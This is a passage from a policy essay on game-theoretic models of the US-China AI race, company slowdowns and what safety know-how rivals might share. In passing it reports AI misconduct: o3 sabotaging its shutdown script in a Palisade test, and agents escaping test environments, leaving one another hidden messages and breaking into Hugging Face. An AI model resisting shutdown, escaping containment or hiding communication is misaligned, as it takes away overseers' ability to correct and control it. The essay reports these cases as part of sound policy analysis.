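
Now suppose racing can lead to a loss of control that harms both countries. The expected harm to each is 5 if only one races and 7 if both do. Subtracting this harm changes the payoffs in the table.

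| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | −5, 5 |
| United States races | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, scoring 6 instead of 5. If China races, the United States still does better by racing. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone.

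If the harm were greater still, say 10 with one racer and 15 with two, holding back would be better whatever the rival did. Holding back against a racing rival makes sense only because a second racer adds to the danger. If a single racer would cause all the harm, a country that holds back suffers it anyway and loses the race, so it will race against a racing rival however terrible the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak result with a more elaborate model, in which players race "as if the risk were not there".

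Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a table like the first one to show how supporters of racing see the race, then reject that view. They argue that supporters may overestimate the prize, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. The second objection is a good one, because both tables above assume that one country's choice doesn't affect the other's.

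### The first models

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each team in their model has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which determines its chance of avoiding disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Suppose the most capable team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, for a score of 0.3. A team with a capability of 0.6 can beat it by cutting its safety level to 0.2, for a score of 0.4, but will then probably cause a disaster.

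A disaster gives every team a payoff of zero. A team that also values defeat at zero is no worse off in a disaster than if it loses, so it can easily justify taking risks.

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a normal programme and a faster one that neglects risk. If being first is worth more than the perceived risk, both tend to accelerate. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so it cannot show whether both would prefer that nobody did. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that accounting for risks that build up over time could also create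 conditions for cooperation.

### A model in which disaster can be worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, losing control can harm a state more than winning the race would benefit it. The result depends on five quantities.

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead. At zero they are equal.
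- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of loss of control, C, falls on both states. At C = 2, it is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, measures how unsure it is that a more capable state will win, or that anyone can build a superintelligence at all.
- Safety, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

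A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it faces a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Depending on the numbers, the two states end up in one of four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call "worlds".

- Safe harmony: loss of control would be so costly that each state pauses whatever the other does.
- Trust: each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects a race.
- Subversion: the leading state pauses, and the state behind races to overtake it.
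- Preemption: both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.

Two thresholds separate these situations. Above the first, a state whose rival is pausing does better to pause as well. The formula is:

C = W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × P − 1

Here P is the chance that the rival wins if both make the same choice, which is 0.5 for equal states. B is the boost from racing, (1 − s) ÷ σ. With an uncertainty of 0.1, B is 0.15 ÷ 0.1 = 1.5, and e<sup>−1.5</sup> is about 0.223. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), the threshold is:

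C = 1 ÷ 0.15 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59

Above the second threshold, a state does better to pause even if its rival races:

C = sW ÷ (1 − s) × (e<sup>B</sup> − 1) × P − 1 = 0.85 ÷ 0.15 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1 = 8.86

Two equal states will race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, and both will pause if it is more than about 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds, they face a trust dilemma.

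The probabilities in the model explain why the thresholds are so far apart.

| This state | Its rival | Chance that this state wins safely | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50% | 0% |
| Races | Pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Pauses | Races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Races | Races | 42.5% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points. Pausing is then the better choice only if the state considers catastrophe more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival is already racing, pausing lowers the state's chance of a safe win by 24.3 points but the chance of catastrophe by only 2.7 points, because the rival will probably win and take the same risk. In that case, the state would have to consider catastrophe more than about 9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

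The thresholds move a lot when the assumptions change. These figures come from the same two formulas, for states of equal capability.

| Assumptions | Joint pause is stable above | Pausing pays against a racing rival above |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
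| Racing carries a 30% risk instead of 15% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A state can hold back more easily when it would gain less by winning the AI race, or when it is less sure that anyone can win. Someone who wants both countries to slow down could therefore argue that coming second would be tolerable, as well as that the danger is great.

Subversion requires one state to be ahead. Suppose W, σ and the risk are as in the first calculation, but the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. Once loss of control costs more than about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. By racing against a paused leader, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, which is worth the risk until the cost passes about 3.6. Between those figures, the leader's pause gives the follower a reason to race. Above 3.6, the follower pauses too. Since American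 companies have the strongest systems, this case may describe the two countries better than one in which they are equal, though nobody knows how to convert a lead of several months into the model's capability gap.

### How far to trust the numbers

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent risk by judgement. They say median forecasts for human extinction are often about 5 per cent, and they used a higher figure to include other outcomes, such as permanent loss of control. They cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave disasters of this size at least a 10 per cent chance.

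Raising the risk to 30 per cent makes a joint pause easier to keep but makes pausing alone much harder to justify. This happens because, in the model, a state that doubles its risk also doubles its boost. Real developers, however, can take risks that gain them very little speed. For example, OpenAI's monitors were not running during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and leaving them off probably saved the company hardly any time.

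A pause in this model also differs from a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence and wins, but without any risk. This assumes that enough caution can make superintelligence safe, which Aguirre, one of the paper's authors, seriously doubts in his own work. If it can't, joint restraint means building no superintelligence, and its value depends on how content each country is with the present balance of power. Two equal rivals might well prefer a secure draw to an even chance of being dominated, in which case the thresholds are too high. A country that expected to win would be less willing to accept a draw.

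Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single actor and admit that this is unrealistic. An American president faces elections and may care more about the next two years than the next 20. In both countries, companies make many of the decisions that the model gives to governments.

Governments also act on their own estimates of the cost, which may differ. Suppose the countries are equal and that Washington puts the cost of loss of control at 1.2, while Beijing puts it at 5. Washington races whatever Beijing does, because 1.2 is below the first threshold. At 5, Beijing would keep to a joint pause but would not pause alone, so it races too. If either government's estimate is below the first threshold, both therefore race unless the other's estimate is above the second.

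Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived downside is growing. They cite public letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and President Biden's order that AI developers share safety test results with the government. This is fairly weak evidence about what governments will do. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and the polls were of Americans, not Chinese officials. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

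### Whether each side can see the other stop

In the models above, each side chooses only once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop. Every advance raises the firms' profits but adds to the chance of a disaster that permanently ends all profits. A firm that stops still earns from what it has already built. The paper suggests that the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China.

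At first the profits outweigh the risk, and each firm continues whatever the other does. Later the risk grows large enough that each would stop if the other did. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race then ends at a definite point. A firm that stops doesn't fall far behind, because its rival sees this and no longer has a good reason to continue. A firm with no competitor might still have stopped sooner.

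This can fail if a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped. Neither then dares to stop first, and both may race until disaster is certain. If each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, and trust is low enough, every equilibrium of the model also ends in disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

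Fudenberg and Koh assume a firm that stops can never restart, but a government can restart a programme at any time, so its rival would have to keep watching.

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers fit a trust dilemma, but they could also fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather everyone held back than everyone raced, but would break an agreement to hold back once it had one.

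### The companies that slowed down

Eight months later, without waiting for such an agreement, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His two reasons are the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its successors. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He believes researchers could learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment would greatly reduce the risk.

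His plan has three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, though not a halt to training. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk".

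*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match the promise on evaluators. The next day he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that he expected the new emphasis on safety to have downsides but thought it worthwhile. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI need not wait for new laws or an exemption from competition rules to start.

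Investors may have believed him. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main backers, fell 13 per cent in Tokyo on the Monday after his statement, according to *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The report also says that Altman, like Amodei, insisted that slowing down did not mean stopping.

Trump took the opposite view. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters that month, and he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, he was saying that the winner's advantage, W, is close to 1. A high W makes restraint harder but doesn't rule it out, since a joint pause is stable even at W = 1 if losing control would be bad enough. Amodei also thinks the prize is very large, and differs from Trump mainly in how much he fears a loss of control. Vice President JD Vance said the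 risks concerned him, but he found it odd that AI companies were begging for regulation and suspected "a Trojan horse".

Amodei supports only limited restraint. In his November follow-up, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants a legal speed limit to keep AI from taking over AI research completely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in the company's training.

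These companies could slow down partly because they were ahead. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to nine months. OpenAI's two pauses would have used up roughly a tenth of that lead even if the whole company had stopped work. Nobody has yet seen a company give up most of its lead. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the Council on Foreign Relations' Martin thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a real slowdown unlikely.

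Amodei's plan was also less attractive to Beijing because his September essay asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Beijing responded with hostility, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

### What safety rules cost

Some kinds of restraint cost so little that the race hardly matters in deciding whether to adopt them. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the cost of the safety laws American politicians were then discussing. These laws would mostly require large developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties.

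Alexander supposes that a large company would spend $25 million a year on safety tests, based on the budgets of two non-profit testers, which spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He expects training a future leading model to cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add 0.1 per cent to that cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and extra staff would bring the total closer to 1 per cent. He allows another 1 per cent for further demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With 2 per cent going to safety, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as its rival's could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

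He also equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If the relation is a smooth exponential, losing 2 per cent of computing power means a delay of three to six days. Even if the delay were ten times as long, it would be only one or two months. He contrasts this with a proposal to let Nvidia sell better chips to China, which by one estimate would have cut the American advantage in new computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold.

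The estimate is convincing for the rules it covers, but those rules are light, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that developers need to do much more than publish policies and run tests. A six-month pause in training would set a developer back six months. Roussel and colleagues assume that if a state races while an equal rival pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent, so in their model a state that chooses safety gives up a large advantage. Real safety work probably sets a state back more than the estimate implies but less than this model assumes. A government should start with the measures that reduce risk most per week of delay.

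Alexander argues that some safety measures could help the leader. Better data centre security keeps spies out as well as preventing an AI from escaping. Small rules now might also prevent a panic after an accident, which could slow the industry far more than the rules would.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The case for the United States to race is weaker if China isn't racing. Andrew Lohn (2026) told a commission that advises Congress that China "appears to be competing in a different AI race". In his account, American companies want the most capable system regardless of cost, and hope to build one that can improve itself. Alexander calls China's strategy "fast follow". On this view, China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind while it builds its own chip industry, and plans to win by putting AI into factories, drones and robots sooner. Alexander infers that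 most Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence, because people who did would not be so calm about such a gap. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing yet.

There is evidence on the other side. Alexander thinks Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek is an exception who does believe in superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Critics of a moratorium used that announcement to argue that an American pause would give China the advantage. The gap between American and Chinese models has also turned out smaller than the one to two years Alexander described. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan says Chinese companies are working hard on efficiency "to keep pace with American AI labs" despite their shortage of chips.

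These observations are compatible, because a company can pursue superintelligence while its government mainly wants factories, and a country can try hard to stay close to the leader without trying to pass it. Alexander thinks that Chinese companies have less influence over their government than American ones do, and that a Chinese building boom on the American scale would need state money. If so, Beijing's view matters more than Wu's. The best public evidence suggests that Beijing is not racing to build superintelligence, but its position could change quickly, and a secret programme would leave little public evidence.

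If China is following, an American slowdown would probably slow China too, since part of its progress comes from distilling American models. Chhabra believes that without distillation the American lead would be closer to 18 months. But a follower might use the slowdown to overtake, as in the case of subversion. How likely that is depends on how many chips it has and how much it fears losing control of AI.

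An official in Beijing has less reason to doubt that the other side is racing. American companies openly say they want to build superintelligence, they spend far more on it, and the US president describes AI as a contest that one country will win. The main evidence against this is the September slowdowns by two American companies, which the US government did not join.

Each country also has reason to fear that a joint pause would favour the other. Alexander points out that the United States is building AI while China is still building its chip industry. If both stopped training models, China could keep improving its chips and be in a stronger position when the pause ended. An American negotiator might therefore want the pause to cover Chinese chip factories as well, but that would make it much harder for Beijing to accept. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that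 China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

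## Whether to help a rival keep its AI under control

A government that fears its rival will lose control of a powerful AI system could help the rival's engineers prevent that. American developers might show Chinese developers how to catch an agent that has escaped its test environment, or vice versa. But with better control, the rival can also use its AI more effectively, perhaps against the country that helped.

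### Safer to run and easier to misuse

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a tradeoff between two disasters. An AGI with its own aims might take power from people, while one that obeyed its operators might let them dominate everyone else. Alignment makes loss of control less likely but also removes an obstacle to misuse, because a would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that ignores orders.

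A government can explain to a rival how to train a model to follow instructions, but the rival decides whose instructions the model follows. Developers could in principle align an AGI with everybody's interests, so that no group could turn it on another, but a government that helps a rival can't make that choice for it.

The most common alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. As RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out, the raters can reward Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality. In a later variant called constitutional AI, another model does the rating. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote its inventors' warning that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

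The tradeoff also appears in Aguirre's checklist for meaningful control. One of its five properties is that operators can change a system's goal. This lets them correct a mistake, but it also lets new officials direct the system against a new enemy. An AI that kept its original goals would be harder to repurpose but also harder to correct.

Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to seize power but too unreliable for its operators to use in an elaborate plot. Equally, its operators might be able to order one catastrophic attack but unable to rule out a takeover. RAND worries that safety measures, or "seatbelts and brakes", would let Chinese organisations move faster on AI. An army that would have kept an erratic system out of its weapons might install a slightly better one, which could then start a crisis by mistake. In that case the help would have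 made a loss of control more likely.

Some measures reduce both dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list outside assessments before release, legal liability for harm, checks on who customers are, and anything that slows a race. They also think research on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs, does not lead directly to catastrophic misuse. But these measures mostly restrain customers and companies. They do much less to restrain a government that directs the developers itself, which is the case a rival worries about.

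### What each kind of help gives away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint safety research between rivals might make everyone's AI more capable, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival's people a chance to commit sabotage. They conclude that research on verification and shared protocols carries less risk than shared computing facilities or tests. They don't assess alignment techniques as a separate kind of cooperation, but they mention human feedback as an example of safety work that also makes models perform better.

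| Kind of help | What the rival gains in safety | What the rival gains in power |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Warning of failures it may soon have itself | Little, unless the report explains an attack in detail |
| Shared protocols | Procedures for testing models, handling incidents and guarding weights | Little, though it may deploy AI more boldly |
| Verification methods | Less reason to rush, because it can check that others are keeping their word | Hardly any AI ability, but perhaps knowledge of the other side's hardware and security |
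| Tests for dangerous abilities | A chance to find a danger before release | A way to measure progress towards the same abilities |
| Alignment techniques | Systems that follow instructions more reliably | The same reliability in spying and weapons |

Sharing incident reports would probably improve safety the most for the least risk. A Chinese developer that read how OpenAI's agents left one another messages in a shared software store could search its own systems for the same thing, and would learn nothing about building a stronger model. The reports should leave out how the agents got out, because any attacker could use an unrepaired software flaw. The two countries would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report, and who hears about it. The United States could learn from China, where all three AI regulations in force at the start of 2025 required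 some form of incident reporting, according to RAND.

Protocols codify what both sides already know, so they reveal little. Bucknall and colleagues suggest standards for securing model weights that wouldn't describe any company's defences, much as countries share encryption standards but build their own systems. But a government that helps a rival secure its weights also makes them harder for its own spies to steal, and makes the rival's data centres harder to sabotage if it ever wants to stop a dangerous project. The table leaves out this drawback.

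Verification research can provide ways to check claims about, for example, how much computing power a training run used, without improving the model. But an inspector in a data centre may notice how its security works, and a partner that helps design the checking equipment could hide a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the equipment in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

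Tests are riskier to share. RAND observes that a test of hacking skill can also serve as training material for hacking. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and anyone can use these methods. For example, telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction in. It is safer to share ways of testing the monitors that watch a model. Developers were also weakest in this area in the summer of 2026.

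Interpretability research is mainly meant to let engineers check that a model is safe, but RAND says that in a few cases its discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Sharing it could therefore also help a rival build more efficient AI. Efficiency matters most to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese developers are.

### Exchanges that need no treaty

Sheehan (2026) makes the most carefully limited proposal, "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a July essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would work on safety because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two would also exchange warnings and testing methods, with any binding agreements a bonus.

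Sheehan thinks this could work without trust, because the aim is to be confident that the other side understands the risk, not that its intentions are good. An official can easily say that the government takes a risk seriously, but it is much harder to discuss that risk with specialists for two days without having thought about it. Such evidence could matter a lot in a trust dilemma. Sheehan admits that it can't settle the question, since people who fully understand a danger may still decide to accept it.

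Sheehan also offers a rule for choosing what to share. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, a country would probably want even its adversaries to use it. We can test this with the invented numbers from the earlier calculation. A rival has an 85 per cent chance of keeping control, its use of the system does your country 1 unit of harm, and a loss of control does 5. The technique cuts the chance of losing control by a quarter, from 15 per cent to 11.25. If a more capable system does proportionately more harm in the rival's hands, the totals are as follows.

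| Harm from loss of control, compared with the rival's use | Without help | 25% safer, 2% more capable | 25% safer, 20% more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| 5 times as bad | 1.60 | 1.47 | 1.63 |
| 20 times as bad | 3.85 | 3.16 | 3.32 |

In the middle row, sharing the technique benefits you as long as it makes the rival's system less than about 17 per cent more harmful to you. In the top row it never does, so an official who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a loss of control has no reason to help, however good the technique. People who agree about every technical fact may therefore still disagree about helping, because they differ in which disaster they fear more. Nobody can measure safety or capability this precisely, so the rule is a guide to what to look for.

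Others have made similar proposals. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest exchange of technical practice on hacking, weapons and unreliable systems, leaving out export controls. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the two countries could do joint research, report incidents and attack each other's models in tests without having the same laws. The Center for American Progress (2026) wants the two governments to talk specifically about losing control of the most advanced models. Singer (2026), also at Carnegie, concedes that there will never be a good time for such diplomacy but thinks 2026 is a much better time than 2024.

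### Two larger bargains

According to a summary in Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*, Sebastian Mallaby came back from four Chinese cities convinced that US chip controls had failed to stop China from building powerful AI. He argues that Washington should give them up in return for a joint policy with China to keep advanced AI away from dangerous third parties, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

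Such a deal is attractive because a terrorist group or desperate regime with a powerful model could threaten both countries, whichever of them built it. But the strongest models that such groups can download are Chinese, so Beijing would have to stop its companies from publishing the weights of their best models, which is how they have won customers abroad. Countries that now choose freely between American and Chinese models would lose from the deal and might not enforce it. Washington would also be giving China far more than it would by exchanging safety methods, since more chips would let China run more AI of every kind, including military AI.

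Sheehan rejects this sort of trade on principle, arguing that making AI safe is a hard problem that keeps changing, and that a government that worked on it only as a concession would do it half-heartedly. That is a strong point about alignment research, but it applies less to Mallaby's bargain, because a company either publishes its weights or doesn't, and everyone can see which.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) go furthest, proposing in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the two governments back a single laboratory, which would be the best in the world. They note that both countries seem to believe that whoever wins the AI race will rule the world, and they think racing has serious downsides, as it did with nuclear weapons. A month earlier, they had argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that the right response to China's progress was to collaborate.

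In a joint laboratory, two rival governments would share operator control of the AI instead of each trying to control how the other uses its own system. Neither could secretly use the system against the other as long as both had staff there who understood what it was doing. Bucknall and colleagues similarly argue that sharing computing facilities would make it easier for each partner to notice the other moving towards a decisive ability.

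But each partner could also copy the weights and continue alone at home, and each would know that the other could do the same. The two governments would have to agree on what the system was for and who had the authority to shut it down. Speed would also be a problem. ITER, the fusion reactor that rival powers are building together in France, was nine years behind schedule when Bucknall and colleagues wrote, and private companies were on course to overtake it. A joint AI laboratory that ran as late would not remove the danger from OpenAI, Moonshot or any other developer that kept working on advanced AI.

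### Objections from Washington

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the most complete case against cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg distrust Chinese promises because of Beijing's record with trade agreements. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey an AI agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't. They compare the violations they expect from China with Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's breaches of nuclear agreements.

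This weakens any plan that relies on promises, including Mallaby's and the joint laboratory. It barely weakens Sheehan's, which has no promise to break. A Chinese developer that learned how to spot a runaway agent but didn't look for one would mainly endanger itself. Protocols fall in between. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese companies and officials have sometimes pushed through international standards that favoured them and then imposed those standards on foreign firms in China, though they consider this the exception.

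Another objection is that shared know-how leaks. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would share nuclear materials and expertise for civilian use. Dodge and Hochberg point out that some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. A related argument, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, is that a smaller gap between American and Chinese AI makes it easier for China to threaten the United States. The piece accepts a narrow dialogue but supports keeping up the pressure on China in every other way.

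The usual reply is that China's researchers are good enough to find most of the same methods themselves. RAND partly accepts this but answers that even a few months' lead could be important if AI progress speeds up. A more practical reply is that a list of warning signs for a misbehaving agent would give away very little compared with the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic says Chinese developers used to copy Claude's abilities. The leakage argument is a convincing reason not to share alignment techniques or hacking tests, but a weak one for withholding incident reports.

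Dodge and Hochberg also suspect that talks are a way to slow the leader, since China could catch up by ignoring rules that delayed everyone else. That is a fair worry about limits on development, but exchanging safety methods need not delay anyone much.

They conclude that the United States should deny China the technology and go "as quickly as possible", but some of their evidence fits this conclusion poorly. They cite a May 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to keep such systems from spreading. It is at least as good a reason for the country that builds them to be careful, and denying China chips does not stop an American model from resisting shutdown.

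### Doubts in Beijing

Many Chinese officials have the opposite suspicion, that Washington uses safety to keep China behind. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao, of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that a House committee's claims about Chinese theft, whether or not it can fully substantiate them, lead American policymakers to see technological competition as a matter of national security. She warns that barriers built in the name of security could stifle AI development worldwide.

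An official in Beijing may see talks on AI safety as an invitation to explain China's weaknesses to a country that is still trying to weaken it, and it isn't hard to find support for this view. Dodge and Hochberg say openly that the United States should deny capability to China as broadly as it can. Even some of the friendlier proposals ask China to discuss its safety practices while keeping the chip controls out of the talks, and Sheehan would end the talks if Chinese officials were interested only in trading safety work for looser controls.

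Such an official would also have practical worries. A full account of how Chinese models fail would show American hackers where to attack them, and American politicians might quote it as grounds for a ban. A rival's software for monitoring AI agents would need access to everything the agents did, so a hidden flaw in it could be worth more to a spy than the model itself. Developing such tools in the open would reduce this risk, because Chinese engineers could read every line of code before using them. Incident reports could leave out how to repeat the failure, but politicians could still use them to argue for a ban.

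The stakes on both sides of the tradeoff between loss of control and misuse also look higher from Beijing. If Chinese researchers found a reliable way to control AI agents and gave it to the Americans, they would strengthen the country with the most capable models and the most chips. But those models would also do the most damage if they escaped, and the agents that broke into other people's computers in 2026 were American. A Chinese official who feared a loss of control five times as much as American dominance would have good reason to share the method.

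Some of the help would also go from China to the United States. Sheehan thinks the next advance in testing could well come from Chinese researchers, and that American officials could learn from how China registers and tests models without slowing its industry much. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI figures showing that monthly output of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. The column concludes that Chinese officials already take the risks seriously and need persuading only that safety isn't a pretext for holding China back. The number of papers is some evidence of what researchers think, but weaker evidence of what officials think.

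An offer might persuade them if it requires no concessions from China and doesn't depend on its staying behind. American companies made such an offer by accident when OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their incidents. Chinese developers could read them the same day, without talks or conditions. An article in Tech Policy Press gives a commercial reason to keep publishing such accounts. If each country believes the other's models are unsafe, each will eventually ban them, and both countries' companies will lose customers and useful tools.

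Some Chinese commentators want more than this. In May 2026 an opinion article in the state-run Beijing Review (2026) suggested joint approaches to classifying risks, assessing safety and attacking models in tests. It named problems including false answers, data breaches, bias and malicious use. These are easier to discuss than loss of control because neither government has to admit that it might not control its own AI.

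### American help with nuclear safety

There is a precedent for helping a rival make its most dangerous technology safer. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and an early PAL was simple enough to explain without revealing how the bomb worked.

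The United States did not offer every country the same help. RAND says American officials held back from helping Pakistan partly because they feared better locks would encourage it to keep its weapons closer to readiness. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that specialists at China's test site told Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, that they wanted PALs too. Agnew supported the idea but couldn't convince the American government. By 1994 Hecker and colleagues thought China might have got help from Russia instead.

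Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, visited China's weapons laboratories in October 1994 to explore working together. The Americans had concluded that the Chinese built their warheads for reliability and relied on careful handling for safety. Apparently an accidental explosion at one point in a Chinese warhead could set off a nuclear blast, which American designs are meant to prevent. The Chinese hosts wanted to work on this problem. The State Department limited the programme to stopping the spread of weapons and guarding nuclear material, and in the process Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists.

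The programme still produced a full system for protecting nuclear material, which the two sides demonstrated at an institute in Beijing in June 1998. The programme collapsed the next year, after a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs. The suspicion had a basis, since an informant had shown the CIA in 1995 that China held detailed information about an American warhead. But Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the scandal, was never charged with espionage and pleaded guilty only to mishandling restricted information. Official cooperation on nuclear security later resumed but has stalled again. In July 2026 NTI, a non-profit group, was still holding talks between experts at a centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

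Hecker believes that cooperation helped make China a responsible nuclear power, and that Americans exaggerate how much China owes to theft. He helped create the programme he is defending, which is a reason for some caution about his judgement. Sceptics can cite his own report that his hosts' laboratory tested a nuclear device during the week of his visit. A later history describes the test as a step towards missiles with several warheads. The same scientists wanted better weapons as well as safer ones. Supporters of cooperation can cite his view that when the Soviet Union cut off its aid to China's bomb programme in the late 1950s, it put the programme on a more successful path than continued help would have done.

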